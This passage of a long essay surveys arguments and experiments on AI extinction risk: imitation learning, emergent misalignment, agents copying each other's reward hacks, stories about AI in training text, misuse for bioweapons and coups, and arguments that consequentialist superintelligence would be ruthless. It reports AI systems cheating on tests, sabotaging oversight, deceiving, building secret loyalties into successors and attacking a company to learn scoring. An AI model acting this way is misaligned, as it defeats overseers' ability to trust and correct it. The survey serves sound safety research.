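Cohen and Hutter (2025), in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, defend nearly the opposite view. No human has ever gained total control over humanity, and very few would accept human extinction if they did. A system that took control and then let everyone die would therefore imitate humans very poorly in both respects. Training pushes an imitator towards behaviour that nobody can tell apart from a human's, so anyone who predicts that it will end in extinction should have to justify every step of their argument.

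They then answer six counterarguments. The one closest to Amodei's comes from a 2022 short story by the writer Gwern Branwen, in which an imitator comes to believe that its own recent actions are part of a superintelligence's origin story, and continues the story accordingly. Cohen and Hutter reply that this belief is false and fits the data worse than the true explanation, that ordinary people wrote the text. Someone could induce the belief deliberately by giving the model the opening of such a story, but the author the model is imitating doesn't know how to take over the world. Writing that a machine seized every power station doesn't give it control of any, even if somebody connects the text to the internet.

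The other five arguments mostly suppose that some part of the imitator acquires an agenda of its own:

1. Yudkowsky suggested in 2008 that good prediction requires a part that decides what to think about, and that this part would take over the world to make its predictions more accurate. Cohen and Hutter answer that its goal expires as soon as the prediction comes out. Nothing it has done has ever visibly affected anything outside the calculation either, so the simplest theory it could hold is that its actions have no effects there.
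2. Christiano suggested that a very open-minded predictor might take seriously the idea that intelligent beings elsewhere are broadcasting its data and will slip in a few well-timed errors. For this to work, the beings would have to pick our world out of all those worth exploiting. A theory that picks out our world directly and leaves out the beings is simpler, so the predictor should prefer it.
3. The AI researcher David Krueger suggested that "do X in the best possible way" is a simpler idea than "do X as a human would", so an imitator might learn the first. But even very careful human work looks nothing like seizing the planet to make certain of success, and an advanced imitator could tell the difference.
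4. Yudkowsky later argued that anything able to simulate human planning must contain a planner. Cohen and Hutter say that it would contain a planner of the human sort, which is a bit lazy. It would also produce plans as part of a prediction, with nothing to carry them out.
5. Hubinger and colleagues described a hidden planner that behaves well throughout training in order to act freely afterwards. Cohen and Hutter point out that the original examples concerned reinforcement learning. In an imitator, the planner's only job during training would be to approve what the imitating part had already worked out. A rock could do that, they say, so training would tend to wear the planner away.

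The reply to Hubinger and colleagues is the least secure, and Cohen and Hutter admit that it depends on how the network is built. But the replies hold up well as a set, because several of Cohen and Hutter's opponents claimed only that these outcomes were possible, not that they were likely.

The basic argument relies partly on the fact that nobody has ever controlled all of humanity, but this is evidence mainly about what people can do, not what they want. Many rulers have taken as much power as they could get, and a faithful imitation of one of them, given far greater means, might take the rest. But hardly anyone has ever wanted everyone dead, so imitation gives more protection against extinction than against permanent disempowerment.

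### How far an imitator can exceed its models

Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, prove that for one kind of imitator, an event that would be extremely unlikely with the person it copies in charge stays unlikely with the imitator in charge. The imitator keeps several descriptions of the person and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns. If three descriptions give an action 30, 20 and 5 per cent, the imitator takes it with a probability of 5 per cent. Any probability left over after all the actions is the chance that the imitator asks the person what to do. In a toy simulation, it asked about 490 times in 32,768 steps.

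The bound is very loose. Suppose an imitator makes 1,000 choices between two actions, initially gives the correct description of the person a 50 per cent probability, and keeps any description with at least 5 per cent of the combined weight of itself and those ranked above it. The formula then guarantees a risk below 1 per cent only for events that the person would cause less than about once in 10^19,900 tries. There is also up to a 10 per cent chance that the imitator discards the correct description, in which case the guarantee no longer holds. In practice, the theorem protects only against things the person would never do. It also assumes that the system considers the correct description and that somebody remains available to answer its questions, neither of which is assured for ordinary language models.

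None of this limits an imitator to the skill of the people it imitates. Suppose three people each answer questions correctly 80 per cent of the time and make their mistakes independently. An imitator that always gives their most common answer will be right about 90 per cent of the time, more often than any of them. Amodei also expects developers to run millions of copies of a model at 10 to 100 times human speed. Even if each copy perfectly imitated a person, together they could do things that no person ever has.

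### What reinforcement changes

Cohen and Hutter exempt only imitators from their warning about extinction. They regard reinforcement learners that plan over long periods as a real threat of extinction, and want regulators to treat the two differently. Today's leading models are both, since they are trained by reinforcement learning with a KL penalty for departing from an imitator's behavior.

The language-model experiment by Cohen and colleagues shows how loose that tie can be. Their agent played a teacher in a written conversation and earned more reward the more positive the student's replies sounded. An empty reply counted as neutral and earned half the maximum reward. When allowed to diverge from the imitator by up to 20 nats in total, the agent learned to say nothing, which led the student to say nothing back. The first few silences used up much of the allowance, but once silence had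 become the pattern, continuing it added almost no divergence. Another model compared transcripts and judged the original imitator the better teacher 89 per cent of the time. Few real teachers would behave like this, but a modest amount of reinforcement produced it.

This undoes part of the reply to Branwen's story. A novelist can't work out how to take over the world, but reinforcement learning can make a model better at planning than any novelist, and the model may still know how to play the villain it learned from the novelist's text. Reinforcement learning could also discourage such a character, because rewards for finishing long tasks favour diligence, and a model inclined to grand villainy would score lower unless it hid that inclination completely.

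### Narrow training and broad misconduct

Experiments have shown that a small amount of bad training can change a model's character. Betley and colleagues discovered this effect in 2025 when they fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests, each paired with code that contained a security hole. The model then gave malicious answers to questions that had nothing to do with programming. They named the effect emergent misalignment.

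Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, reproduced the effect at OpenAI and extended it to wrong advice about health, law, money, car maintenance and other subjects. They asked each model 44 questions and counted answers as misaligned if they showed an intent to harm or control people, or encouraged illegal or unethical acts. When asked for ways to make money quickly, a model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting. Training on subtly wrong advice caused slightly more misalignment than training on ridiculous advice. The effect also appeared in a reasoning model that was rewarded for wrong answers but never shown an example of one. The researchers took this as a sign that the bad character was already present in some form and easy to bring out.

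They then looked for it inside GPT-4o with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a network's activity into components that people can often interpret. Out of 2.1 million components, they found ten that strongly controlled the misbehaviour. The most important one represents what they call a toxic persona. Strengthening it made a normal model malicious, and weakening it stopped a malicious model from misbehaving. A "bad boy" persona also appeared in the written reasoning of some reasoning models. This is good evidence that training can select a character, as Marks and colleagues propose.

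The damage is widespread, but Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* that it varies from question to question. They also found that a model's internal activity on a question before the bad training helps predict how badly it will answer that question afterwards.

In these experiments, someone chose or rewarded the bad examples. Developers are more likely to produce a bad character by accident, through reward hacking, which means earning a high score by exploiting flaws in the grading. MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic tested this in 2025 using the company's real training environments. According to Amodei, Claude cheated despite instructions not to, then behaved destructively in other ways, as though it had concluded that it was a bad person. The researchers solved the problem by telling Claude that cheating was welcome because it would help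 them understand the environments.

Wang and colleagues got a milder result from models that had learned to cheat on real programming tasks. They found more deception and more sabotage of oversight, but no general malice. The persona account may explain the difference, since cheating is stronger evidence of bad character in someone who has been told not to cheat. The sabotage of oversight matters more for loss of control than advice about bank robbery does, because a model that recommends crimes to strangers is easy to catch.

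### Stories about AI in the training text

In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) directly tested Amodei's worry about science fiction. They trained small language models, with 6.9 billion parameters each, from scratch on about 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) and varied only what the text contained about AI. One model learned from ordinary web text and another from the same text with most discussion of AI removed. Two more learned from ordinary text plus about 1 per cent of invented documents, such as news stories, lectures and film plots, about AIs in high-stakes situations. The AIs behaved badly in one model's documents and well in the other's.

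The researchers then told each model that it was an AI and gave it situations with two possible actions. In one, the model was designing its successor and could make the new system loyal to the developers' goals or secretly loyal to the model's own. The table gives the share of bad choices before post-training. The invented documents covered situations like those in the first column of figures, but not those in the second.

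| Training text | Situations the documents covered | Other situations |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about badly behaved AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

What people write about AI therefore affects how a model acts when it is given the role of an AI. But a model that picked at random would choose badly 50 per cent of the time, so the scores of 45 and 51 per cent look more like random choice than a preference for bad actions. The bad stories made little difference in the situations they covered and none in others, while the good stories made a very large difference in both kinds of situation.

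Some of this effect remained after post-training. When instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on ordinary text still chose badly 34 per cent of the time, compared with 9 per cent for the one trained on good examples. Oddly, the model trained on extra bad stories behaved better after post-training than the ordinary one, though bad stories added near the end of the initial training did have a lasting effect. The models were too weak to carry out any of the actions they chose, and their post-training included none of the reinforcement learning that leading companies now use. The study supports the first step in Amodei's example, that stories shape a model's inclinations. It also suggests that developers can fix the problem cheaply by adding better stories.

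### Cheating that spreads between agents

Models also imitate one another. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents built on six leading models. Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test that correct code would fail. An honest agent could submit correct code anyway or report the fault. The instructions forbade writing code just to pass the faulty test.

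Agents running on one OpenAI model broke this rule 7 per cent of the time when they worked alone. In teams with a shared record of everyone's work, 33 per cent broke it in the first round, when the record was still empty. Vaid traced the increase to one sentence in the team instructions, which said that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. Once the record showed a teammate's cheat as accepted, 94 per cent of the agents that saw it cheated too, compared with 4 per cent of those that saw only honest work.

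Marking cheats as rejected only partly solved the problem. An AI reviewer that read the code rejected all but one of 172 cheats, but 34 per cent of the agents that saw them in the record still cheated. Vaid considers two explanations. Agents may treat an accepted cheat as permission, and they often cited the acceptance in their reasoning. A cheat in the record also shows how to pass a test that no honest solution can pass, which would explain why agents copied rejected cheats as well.

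To test how far cheating could spread from one agent, Vaid built 12 networks of 256 agents and planted one cheater in each. Every agent could see the work of six neighbours, without labels showing whether anyone had accepted it. The share of agents that cheated rose from 11 to 30 per cent over three rounds. Among agents with a cheating neighbour, 44 per cent cheated, compared with 2 per cent of the others.

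This is relevant to the hope that AIs would go wrong separately and so keep one another in check. Agents that were mostly honest alone went wrong together because they could read each other's work, even though nobody had given them a common goal. But the misconduct was very minor. The agents gamed one broken test on programming problems, in most cases after the experimenter had planted the first cheat. Copying could spread something worse if one agent started it, but the experiments don't show whether agents would copy an act that hurt someone as readily as a shortcut.

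### Whether a bad character would last

Extinction would require a dangerous character to persist, and so far bad characters have been easy to remove. Wang and colleagues trained a model on insecure code until it was broadly malicious, then fully suppressed the malice with about 200 harmless examples. Among Vaid's agents, 70 per cent of those that had seen an accepted cheat cheated again on a new problem in the same conversation, compared with 32 per cent of those that had started with an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figure was 39 per cent. In the large networks, all 3,055 agents that went on to a second problem followed the rule. Warnings also reduced cheating. With one cheater present, 61 of 80 agents cheated when there was no warning, compared with 12 after one warning from an honest agent and 2 after two warnings.

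The ease of changing a model's character is reassuring only while people can change it and know that they should. Two hundred examples will not help if the model passes its tests because it recognises that it is being tested, or if it already controls the computers it runs on. Amodei's point about longer tasks also matters here, because developers are deliberately training models to stick to a purpose for days, and a model that is good at this may stick to a bad purpose. These are reasons to worry about future systems, but they concern concealment, control and persistence, which none of these experiments was designed to measure, so the case for extinction needs separate support for them.

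The results also vary a lot between models. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated in Vaid's experiments, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw a teammate's accepted cheat. This suggests training can prevent this kind of copying, although Vaid cites another study in which an earlier Claude model copied its teammates' cheats far more often than one of OpenAI's models did.

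## Misuse: human intentions in place of machine goals

An AI that reliably does what people ask can still help them do something terrible. The argument from misuse therefore depends on what people will want and requires no prediction about what a machine will want. This makes the argument easier to support in one respect, because many people have murdered strangers or seized whole countries.

Proponents of the misuse argument must show that a person, rather than an AI, would want the disaster or be willing to risk it, and could get access to a capable AI that supplies whatever they lack. They must also show that the defences would fail, including the model's own refusals, the police and everyone else's AI. For extinction, the damage must continue until nobody is left, although very few people would want that.

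Amodei divides misuse into destruction by individuals or small groups and the seizure of power by larger organisations, which worries him more.

### Mass destruction by small groups

Mass killing takes both motive and ability, and Amodei thinks that few people have ever had both. Someone with the skills to release a plague is probably a highly educated specialist with a good career and a lot to lose. Exceptions include the cult Aum Shinrikyo, which killed 14 people with nerve gas on the Tokyo subway in 1995, and Bruce Ivins, a biodefence researcher who seems to have been behind the anthrax attacks of 2001. But neither used a contagious agent, which Amodei believes was beyond their abilities.

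He fears that AI will supply the missing ability by acting as a kind of technical support, helping an ordinary person over weeks or months whenever something goes wrong. Suppose, for illustration, that among a billion adults, one in a million wants to kill as many people as possible and one in 100,000 has the skills to do it. If the two traits are unrelated, the expected number of people with both is 0.01. If AI gives the skills to one adult in 100, that number rises a thousandfold to 10, even though nobody's intentions have changed.

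Amodei thinks the best objection, which he rarely hears, is that people who want to kill might not choose a biological attack. They could infect themselves, couldn't easily choose their victims and would need months of patience. He doesn't want to rely on this, because terrorists such as the 9/11 hijackers have prepared for a long time, and one willing and capable person would be enough. He thinks an attack probably won't happen as soon as it becomes possible, but he sees a serious risk of a major attack over a few years, with deaths potentially in the millions or more.

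Amodei's January 2026 essay also gives Anthropic's own assessment. The company's measurements from mid-2025 suggested that language models might already be doubling or tripling the chance of success in several relevant areas. Anthropic believed that models without safeguards were probably approaching the point where they could help someone with a degree in science or engineering, but not in biology, through the whole process.

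Earlier tests were more reassuring. *Misalignment or misuse?* (Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2025) cites two 2024 studies in which people with a language model did not produce significantly more viable plans for a biological attack than people with only the internet. Models improved between those studies and Anthropic's measurements, and they have improved since. Still, tripling a one-in-1,000 chance of success would raise it only to three in 1,000, and the estimate doesn't cover how many people a successful attack would kill.

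Since mid-2025 Anthropic has used a separate program to detect and block dangerous output, which accounts for close to 5 per cent of some models' running costs. Some other companies do something similar, but in January no law required it, and a company could save money by stopping. Such filters work only while the company controls the model. Once a developer publishes a model's weights (the numbers that make up the network), anyone with the right equipment can run it without a filter and cheaply train it to stop refusing requests.

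Controls outside AI have gaps too. Amodei cites an MIT study in which 36 of 38 gene-synthesis companies filled an order that included a dangerous sequence. A disease also spreads by itself, while defenders have to detect it and organise vaccination or treatment for huge numbers of people.

### From millions of deaths to everyone

A terrible attack is therefore plausible, but it would have to be far worse than the one Amodei describes to threaten human extinction. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, count a risk as catastrophic if it could kill 100 million people or do comparable moral harm. An attack that killed 100 million would leave almost 99 per cent of humanity alive.

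Repeated attacks are one way misuse could come closer to causing extinction. Martin, in *Overview and Analysis of Transformative AI Misuse*, scored a range of scenarios, mostly by intuition, and saw no obvious path from general social decay to existential catastrophe, except where dangerous weapons had spread so widely that the world remained permanently vulnerable. But if each attack killed a tenth of the people still alive, it would take 151 attacks to reduce eight billion people to fewer than 1,000. The attackers would need working laboratories, transport and computers throughout, and, as in Kasirzadeh's scenario, the collapse would probably destroy what they needed to continue.

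Amodei describes one danger that might not have this limit. Mirror life would be made of mirror images of the molecules in natural organisms. Natural organisms might be unable to break it down, so it could spread out of control and, in the worst case, destroy all life on Earth. In 2024 a group of scientists warned that mirror bacteria might be possible within one to a few decades, and Amodei thinks an AI far more capable than those of early 2026 could shorten that time.

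This is the most direct path from misuse to extinction, because nobody would have to hunt down the survivors. But scientists are very unsure whether anyone can make such organisms and what they would do. A person who released them deliberately, knowing the worst case, would have to accept everyone's death and the end of any group or cause they were fighting for. That motive is much rarer than the wish to kill many enemies.

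Ordinary governments can go to war without such a motive, since they fight to win. Martin considers war the most serious form of misuse, with high severity and moderate plausibility. AI could speed up weapons development, make a conflict seem all-or-nothing, and automate military decisions so that a false alarm escalates before anyone can stop it. Martin's example is a war over Taiwan, fought with drone swarms and engineered diseases, that does more damage than a nuclear war. To cause extinction, even that war would have to kill people in remote places that neither side had reason to attack.

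### Seizing power without accomplices

A dictatorship can be an existential catastrophe without killing everyone, because Ord's definition includes an unrecoverable dystopia. The motive is easy to establish, since many people have wanted to rule. It is harder to show that somebody could take control of the world and that nobody could ever take it back.

Amodei worries most about the Chinese Communist Party, because China combines advanced AI with an autocratic government and a high-tech surveillance state. He ranks democratic governments with advanced AI second, other undemocratic countries with large data centres third, and AI companies fourth. He admits that including AI companies is awkward for him because he runs one.

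Autocrats have always needed people to carry out their orders, and people sometimes refuse. AI could remove this obstacle in several ways:

- A head of state could replace soldiers and officials with systems that obey only the head of state.
- The head of an AI company could have its systems build a secret loyalty into their successors, which would pass it on in turn. Eventually an army might adopt systems that answered to one person outside it.
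- A small group could keep the most capable AI to itself and use it to design weapons, hack into military systems and plan a coup.

The plotters wouldn't need most of the army. Past coups have succeeded with a few battalions that kept other forces from intervening. If the coup took place in the country with the most advanced AI, the plotters could use that advantage against the rest of the world. To stay in power, they could use the tools Amodei describes, such as drones that follow every citizen, surveillance that detects disloyalty before it spreads, and propaganda from AI companions that have been learning about their users for years.

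Amodei also argues that nuclear weapons might not deter a would-be conqueror. AI might find a way to locate nuclear submarines or interfere with warning satellites, or a takeover might rely on surveillance and propaganda and never create a clear moment for a nuclear response. Other countries might hope to develop countermeasures, but he replies that they would need comparable AI, and the leading country might be impossible to catch if its AI builds the next generation. Even a balance of power could leave the world divided among several autocracies, each repressing its own people.

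These replies show that the defences might fail, but the dictatorship would be permanent only if the defences failed everywhere and never recovered. Martin rates the plausibility of global totalitarianism as low, because totalitarian states are rare and a moderate increase in authoritarian rule seems more likely. Such an increase would be bad, but neither existential nor especially stable.

An automated army solves the problem of disloyal soldiers, but after the ruler dies it must obey either an heir or the ruler's old instructions. Heirs can quarrel or change course. Franco chose Juan Carlos to succeed him as head of state, and about three years after Franco's death Spain had a democratic constitution. Following the old instructions involves goal extrapolation, though of an intended goal, because the AI would have to apply a dead ruler's wishes competently for centuries in circumstances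 that neither the ruler nor its training anticipated.

The argument that people could use AI to seize power relies partly on the same premise about extrapolation. An AI that helped conquer the world would have to keep following orders competently in a situation that had never arisen before. If networks produce junk in unfamiliar conditions, a dictator's network will too. The premise is less demanding here because people can direct the AI and correct its mistakes. Helping a small group with laboratory work needs even less extrapolation, since much of the relevant science is in the training text. But that form of misuse gives little reason to expect a permanent loss, unless something like mirror life is possible.

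A permanent dictatorship does not imply extinction either. A ruler who no longer needed workers or soldiers might let most people die, but would presumably keep at least a few alive, including themselves.

### The trade-off with alignment

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung begin with an apparent dilemma about artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which they mean AI that outperforms people at virtually all intellectual work. AGI may take over if it doesn't share its makers' goals, but if it does share them, whoever controls it may use it to take over. Anyone who thinks a machine could defeat humanity for its own purposes should accept that it could do so on someone else's behalf.

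They also argue that there is no strict dilemma, because the risk of misuse depends on whose goals the AI shares. Misuse threatens people whose interests the AI ignores, and an AI aligned with everyone would not ignore anyone's interests. Alignment also comes in degrees. An AI might share human goals closely enough not to seize power, yet be hard to use for a long and complicated plot. Partial alignment might instead do little to prevent a takeover but let someone misuse the AI once, with catastrophic results.

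They also distinguish static from dynamic alignment. An AI is statically aligned with a group if it shares the group's present goals, and dynamically aligned if its goals change along with the group's. Dynamic alignment protects against takeover for longer, but it also makes the AI more useful in a long campaign, because the AI will adopt each new plan.

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung think that many current techniques probably reduce one risk while increasing the other. Training a model to be helpful makes it more useful to everyone, including people with terrible aims. Training it to refuse harmful requests counters this, but users keep finding ways around the refusals. An AI that accepts correction is easier to repair, but also easier to redirect towards a crime. They note that the developers of constitutional AI, in which a model's training feedback comes from another model, acknowledged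 that the method makes harmful systems easier to train.

The argument that alignment can make misuse easier is not a call for companies to give up on alignment. Making a model's good behaviour harder to disrupt could reduce this trade-off, and slowing the race between developers or requiring independent checks before release could lower the risks of both misalignment and misuse.

The trade-off has an awkward consequence for anyone who treats misuse as a continuation of the classic argument. That argument supposes that people fail to control the machine, whereas deliberate misuse on a large scale supposes that somebody succeeds. Let p be the probability that people can control very powerful AI, m the chance of an existential catastrophe if they can, and t the chance if they can't. The overall risk is

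p × m + (1 − p) × t

Suppose t is 50 per cent and m is 5 per cent. If p is 20 per cent, the overall risk is 41 per cent. If good news about alignment raises p to 90 per cent, the overall risk falls to 9.5 per cent, even though the risk from misuse rises. The overall risk would stay at 41 per cent only if m or t rose as well.

Someone who hears such news is therefore right to worry less about takeover and more about misuse. Changing arguments for this reason is respectable and needn't be the motivated reasoning that Ngo and Garfinkel warned about. But anyone who does so and keeps the same estimate of extinction risk needs a further argument, because misuse by powerful actors mainly risks dictatorship, so m should be lower for extinction alone than for existential catastrophes in general.

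Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum list misuse alongside takeover, preventive war, accumulating disruption and a gradual transfer of power to AI. They argue that these five risks rest on different assumptions, so rejecting one gives little reason to reject the others. That is true of assumptions about the AI's goals, but takeover and world domination by misuse share another assumption, that AI would give whoever directs it, human or machine, a decisive advantage over everyone else. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum question whether the first country to build AGI could completely dominate the rest. If it couldn't, both risks become less likely.

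### Whether AI differs from other powerful technologies

Sceptics can accept that people will misuse AI but reply that people misuse every powerful technology. Explosives, aircraft and nuclear physics have helped people kill, and societies have limited the damage with laws, police and treaties. On this view, AI needs similar regulation but does not justify talk of extinction.

One reply is that AI is unusually broad. The same system can help with biology, hacking, propaganda and military strategy, so a treaty against one weapon would leave the others available. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung add that AGI differs from other technologies that only some people have because it is by definition so powerful. But a definition can't show that anyone will build such a system or that intellectual superiority is enough to dominate the world.

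AI can also spread more easily than nuclear weapons, because a published model is easy to copy. Amodei quotes the computer scientist Bill Joy, who warned 25 years earlier that newer technologies would put extreme destruction within reach of small groups, whereas nuclear weapons had required rare materials and large facilities. This contrast with nuclear weapons is weaker for the most capable AI systems, which need enormous numbers of advanced chips. Amodei relies on this bottleneck when he proposes to stop selling such chips to China.

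Speed is another difference, since laws usually take years. Defenders will have fast AI too, which may be enough against cyberattacks. AI helps less against a disease, because defenders still have to produce vaccines and get them to people.

The most important difference is that AI could replace human accomplices. Even a nuclear arsenal needs operators, who can refuse an order. Fully automated forces would remove that check, and giving ordinary citizens their own AI systems would not restore it. A lone attacker would also have less need to recruit an expert, who might go to the police.

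This is a good answer to the claim that AI is nothing special, but it applies best to dictatorship. It gives less support to the extinction conclusion, because the main obstacles to extinction have been that hardly anyone wants everyone dead and that killing everyone is very hard, rather than a shortage of helpers.

### Disasters that nobody intends

Human extinction may not require anyone to want it. Krueger (2023), in *Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy*, objects to sorting AI disasters into accidents and misuse because "accident" makes a disaster sound unforeseeable when developers should have known better, and "misuse" suggests a villain, although almost nobody wants to destroy the world. Krueger thinks most of the existential risk is "structural", like climate change. Most people are somewhat selfish and will accept some risk to everyone in exchange for a large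 benefit to themselves.

In *Misalignment and misuse*, Grace (2020) describes a disaster that fits neither label. Bob can save his struggling business by buying an AI that plans its strategy. He suspects that if everyone does this, such systems will control everything within a few hundred years, but he buys it anyway. The systems end up devoting all the resources in the universe to keeping twenty-first-century businesses thriving. Bob knowingly chose to contribute to this outcome, but it also depended on the AIs' strange values.

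In the discussion of Krueger's post, Steven Byrnes defended a simpler distinction based on whether the people who switched on an AI wanted it to kill everyone. Byrnes finds it useful because newcomers tend to assume that warnings about AI must be about villains. Rob Bensinger added that a would-be dictator who fails to align an AI belongs with the accidents, since what the dictator wanted no longer matters. That seems right, because we need evidence about what the dictator will do if the AI follows orders, but about what the AI will do if it doesn't.

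Krueger's point helps with the weakest part of the case for misuse. Defenders need to find only enough people willing to run a small risk of extinction, not anyone who wants it. This explains why people would take the risk, but not what would kill everyone. Krueger made a related point in reply to a commenter who wanted to reserve the word "misuse" for operators who do "unsavory things" with obedient AI. He urged people to distinguish such things from extinction and focus on extinction.

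In Grace's example, AI systems destroy the future by pursuing their own goals for centuries, so the example still relies on the premise that misuse was supposed to replace. Byrnes mentions a case that may not need that premise, a war with AGIs on both sides in which humans die in the crossfire. Neither side has to be malicious, and the AIs may be doing exactly what their commanders ordered. But to kill everyone, the AIs would need weapons that could reach the whole population before either side surrendered, or they would have to keep fighting after their commanders were dead.

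## The view that only goal-directed systems threaten extinction

Some defenders of the classic argument agree with its critics about the substitutes. They accept that flawed measures, malicious users and odd characters can do great harm. But they think extinction becomes the likely result only with a consequentialist system, one that chooses actions only by their expected effect on some outcome. On this view, giving up the premise about goals was a mistake, because most of the case for extinction depends on it.

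Steven Byrnes works on the safety of AI that would learn as the brain does. In his February 2026 essay *Why We Should Expect Ruthless Sociopath ASI* (ASI is artificial superintelligence), he sorts people worried about AI into two camps, which he admits is a caricature. The larger camp, which he associates with effective altruism and Anthropic's staff, puts the chance of human extinction from AI between 5 and 50 per cent and worries at least as much about engineered diseases or dictatorship. His own camp thinks even a 50 per cent chance of survival is wildly optimistic. He attributes the extra pessimism to one expectation, that superintelligence will be ruthless by default. If he is right, near-certainty of extinction depends on that expectation.

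### One goal or a hundred

Amodei said the classic argument relies on a hidden assumption that an AI would pursue a single, coherent, narrow goal. MIRI answered with a passage by Yudkowsky, which the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reproduces in *On The Adolescence of Technology*. Yudkowsky says that writers discuss a superintelligence that wants only paperclips because the mechanics are easier to explain. He argues that one that wanted paperclips and staples, or a hundred different things, would produce the same result, because none of those things is a universe full of people enjoying their lives. It would have more terms to add up when it compared actions, such as two points per paperclip, three per staple and a thousand per giant mechanical clock.

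In a simple model, whether an AI with many goals leaves anything for people depends on whether human welfare is one of those goals and whether returns diminish. Suppose the value the AI gets from each goal rises with the logarithm of the resources spent on it, so that each extra unit adds less. The AI does best by giving each goal resources in proportion to its weight, so a hundred equally weighted goals get 1 per cent each. People get nothing if human welfare isn't among the goals, however many there are. If human welfare has a billionth of the total weight, it gets a billionth of the resources, and a billionth of the Sun's output is about 20,000 times the energy humanity now uses. Without diminishing returns, everything goes to whichever goal yields the most value per unit, so a slight concern for people would get them nothing.

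The length of the list therefore matters if each entry is another chance to include people. If each entry has an independent 1 per cent chance of including them, a list of a hundred entries has a 63 per cent chance. If the chance per entry is one in a million, the same list has about a 1 in 10,000 chance. Yudkowsky thinks the chance per entry is so small that a hundred entries make no practical difference, and that it would remain negligible even if training on human text multiplied it many times. That is a claim about what training produces, so Amodei's evidence that models inherit humanlike motives is directly relevant.

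*Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, an online supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's book, argues that even an AI's concern for people would probably go wrong. The AI's other preferences would distort it, much as people who love nature might still remove its parasites. There are also many ways to interpret a wish for free people to get what they want. An AI might grant every request until somebody asked for humanity's destruction, hold everyone to the values of the 2020s forever, or count nematodes as people and build a paradise for them. Yudkowsky and Soares offer these as illustrations, not predictions. Most would be terrible, but humans survive in several, so the examples support existential catastrophe better than extinction.

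Amodei also objected to the assumption that the AI pursues its goals in a clean, consequentialist way. Yudkowsky's reply doesn't address this objection, because his AI already weighs staples against clocks on a single scale and picks whichever action scores highest. People have hundreds of desires and are far less consistent. A hundred goals lead to the same outcome as one only if a system combines them on a single scale. The classic argument therefore never needed a single narrow goal, but it still needs a reason to expect coherence.

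Mowshowitz denies that the danger depends on consequentialism. He argues that power is useful for nearly everything, so a system guided by virtues would also conclude that it should become more powerful, and so would one guided by rules, within the limits of its rules. But a system whose virtues include obedience, or whose rules forbid taking control, has a reason to refuse some kinds of power. Mowshowitz also expects a sufficiently advanced AI to outgrow its psychological complexity and act almost optimally. Byrnes argues more fully for a similar claim.

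### Imitation now, consequences later

In his essay, Byrnes answers an imaginary optimist who points out that hardly any of the minds we know, human or artificial, are ruthless. Byrnes agrees that it would be strange to expect ruthlessness from an arbitrary object, such as a clod of earth. But he argues that an AI that can run innovative companies for years or establish new sciences is different, because random actions would practically never achieve such things. There must be some explanation of how the AI finds the actions that do, and he thinks only two explanations work in practice.

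One is imitation, in which a model learns to predict what a skilled person would do and then does it. Byrnes believes language models get almost all their abilities this way, and that these models are mild because the people they copy mostly are. Cohen and Hutter exempt imitators from their warning for similar reasons.

The other is consequentialism, in which the system has something like desires about the future and searches for actions that will fulfil them. According to Byrnes, anyone who built such systems in the 2010s knows that they exploit every loophole unless their programmers make a special effort to prevent it. The search turns harmless-sounding aims into harsh ones. For example, an AI that values a person's happiness tries to make that happiness as certain as possible, perhaps with drugs, and one that has learned that lying is bad learns to avoid getting caught.

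Byrnes concludes from this that superintelligence will be ruthless and everyone will die, unless researchers first discover how to prevent it. He reaches this conclusion in two cases. In the first, which he expects, language models always depend on imitation and never get far beyond what people know, so somebody eventually reaches superintelligence with a different kind of AI that learns from consequences. In the second, developers reach superintelligence with language models, which they can do only by making them learn from consequences too.

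Byrnes predicts that today's models will behave well, so their good behaviour is not evidence against this argument. That makes the argument hard to test, but he has described two results that would confuse him. He would definitely be confused if a company trained a model by reinforcement learning alone, with no human text, and it wasn't ruthless. He would probably be confused if a model remained mild after so much reinforcement learning that it no longer reasoned in any recognisable language.

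### Objections to Byrnes

Commenters challenged nearly every step of Byrnes's essay. One noted that developers increasingly rely on reinforcement learning, which makes it doubtful that imitation still supplies nearly all of a model's ability. Byrnes cited several papers that play down the contribution of reinforcement, and said that the amount of computing used for it matters less than whether it has outweighed the influence of human text. His claim about imitation has become harder to defend now that AI systems solve research problems whose answers weren't in any training text. More therefore depends on his claim about consequences, for which the evidence is mixed. Models trained with a great deal of reinforcement learning do mostly harmless work, but the agents METR investigated attacked a company to find out how a test was scored.

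The same commenter asked why imitation should stop at what people already know, since perfect imitators of early humans would eventually invent writing, as early humans did. Byrnes replied with a thought experiment in which millions of language models are sealed in a box with a virtual world for thousands of years. He thinks that models of the present kind wouldn't make anything like the progress people have made since 30,000 BC. He argues that they can imitate a person before and after a month of studying category theory, an abstract branch of mathematics, but can't imitate the process that changed that person. A model that read the diaries of a thousand such students would learn category theory and the usual mistakes about it, but not how to create a new field.

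The commenter wondered whether good notes could make up for this, as they might for clever people who forget everything after an hour. Byrnes thought that such people could never invent linear algebra, because learning its connected concepts well enough to add to them takes much longer than an hour. So the models in the box would have to keep updating their own weights, and they would need a way to select which new ideas to keep. If they kept whatever seemed right, later ideas would build on earlier errors. If each new idea depends on the one before and has a 99 per cent chance of being sound, the chance that a chain of 1,000 contains no mistake is about one in 23,000. Byrnes concluded that the models would need some test of success, and that as they learned from it over centuries, the influence of human text would fade.

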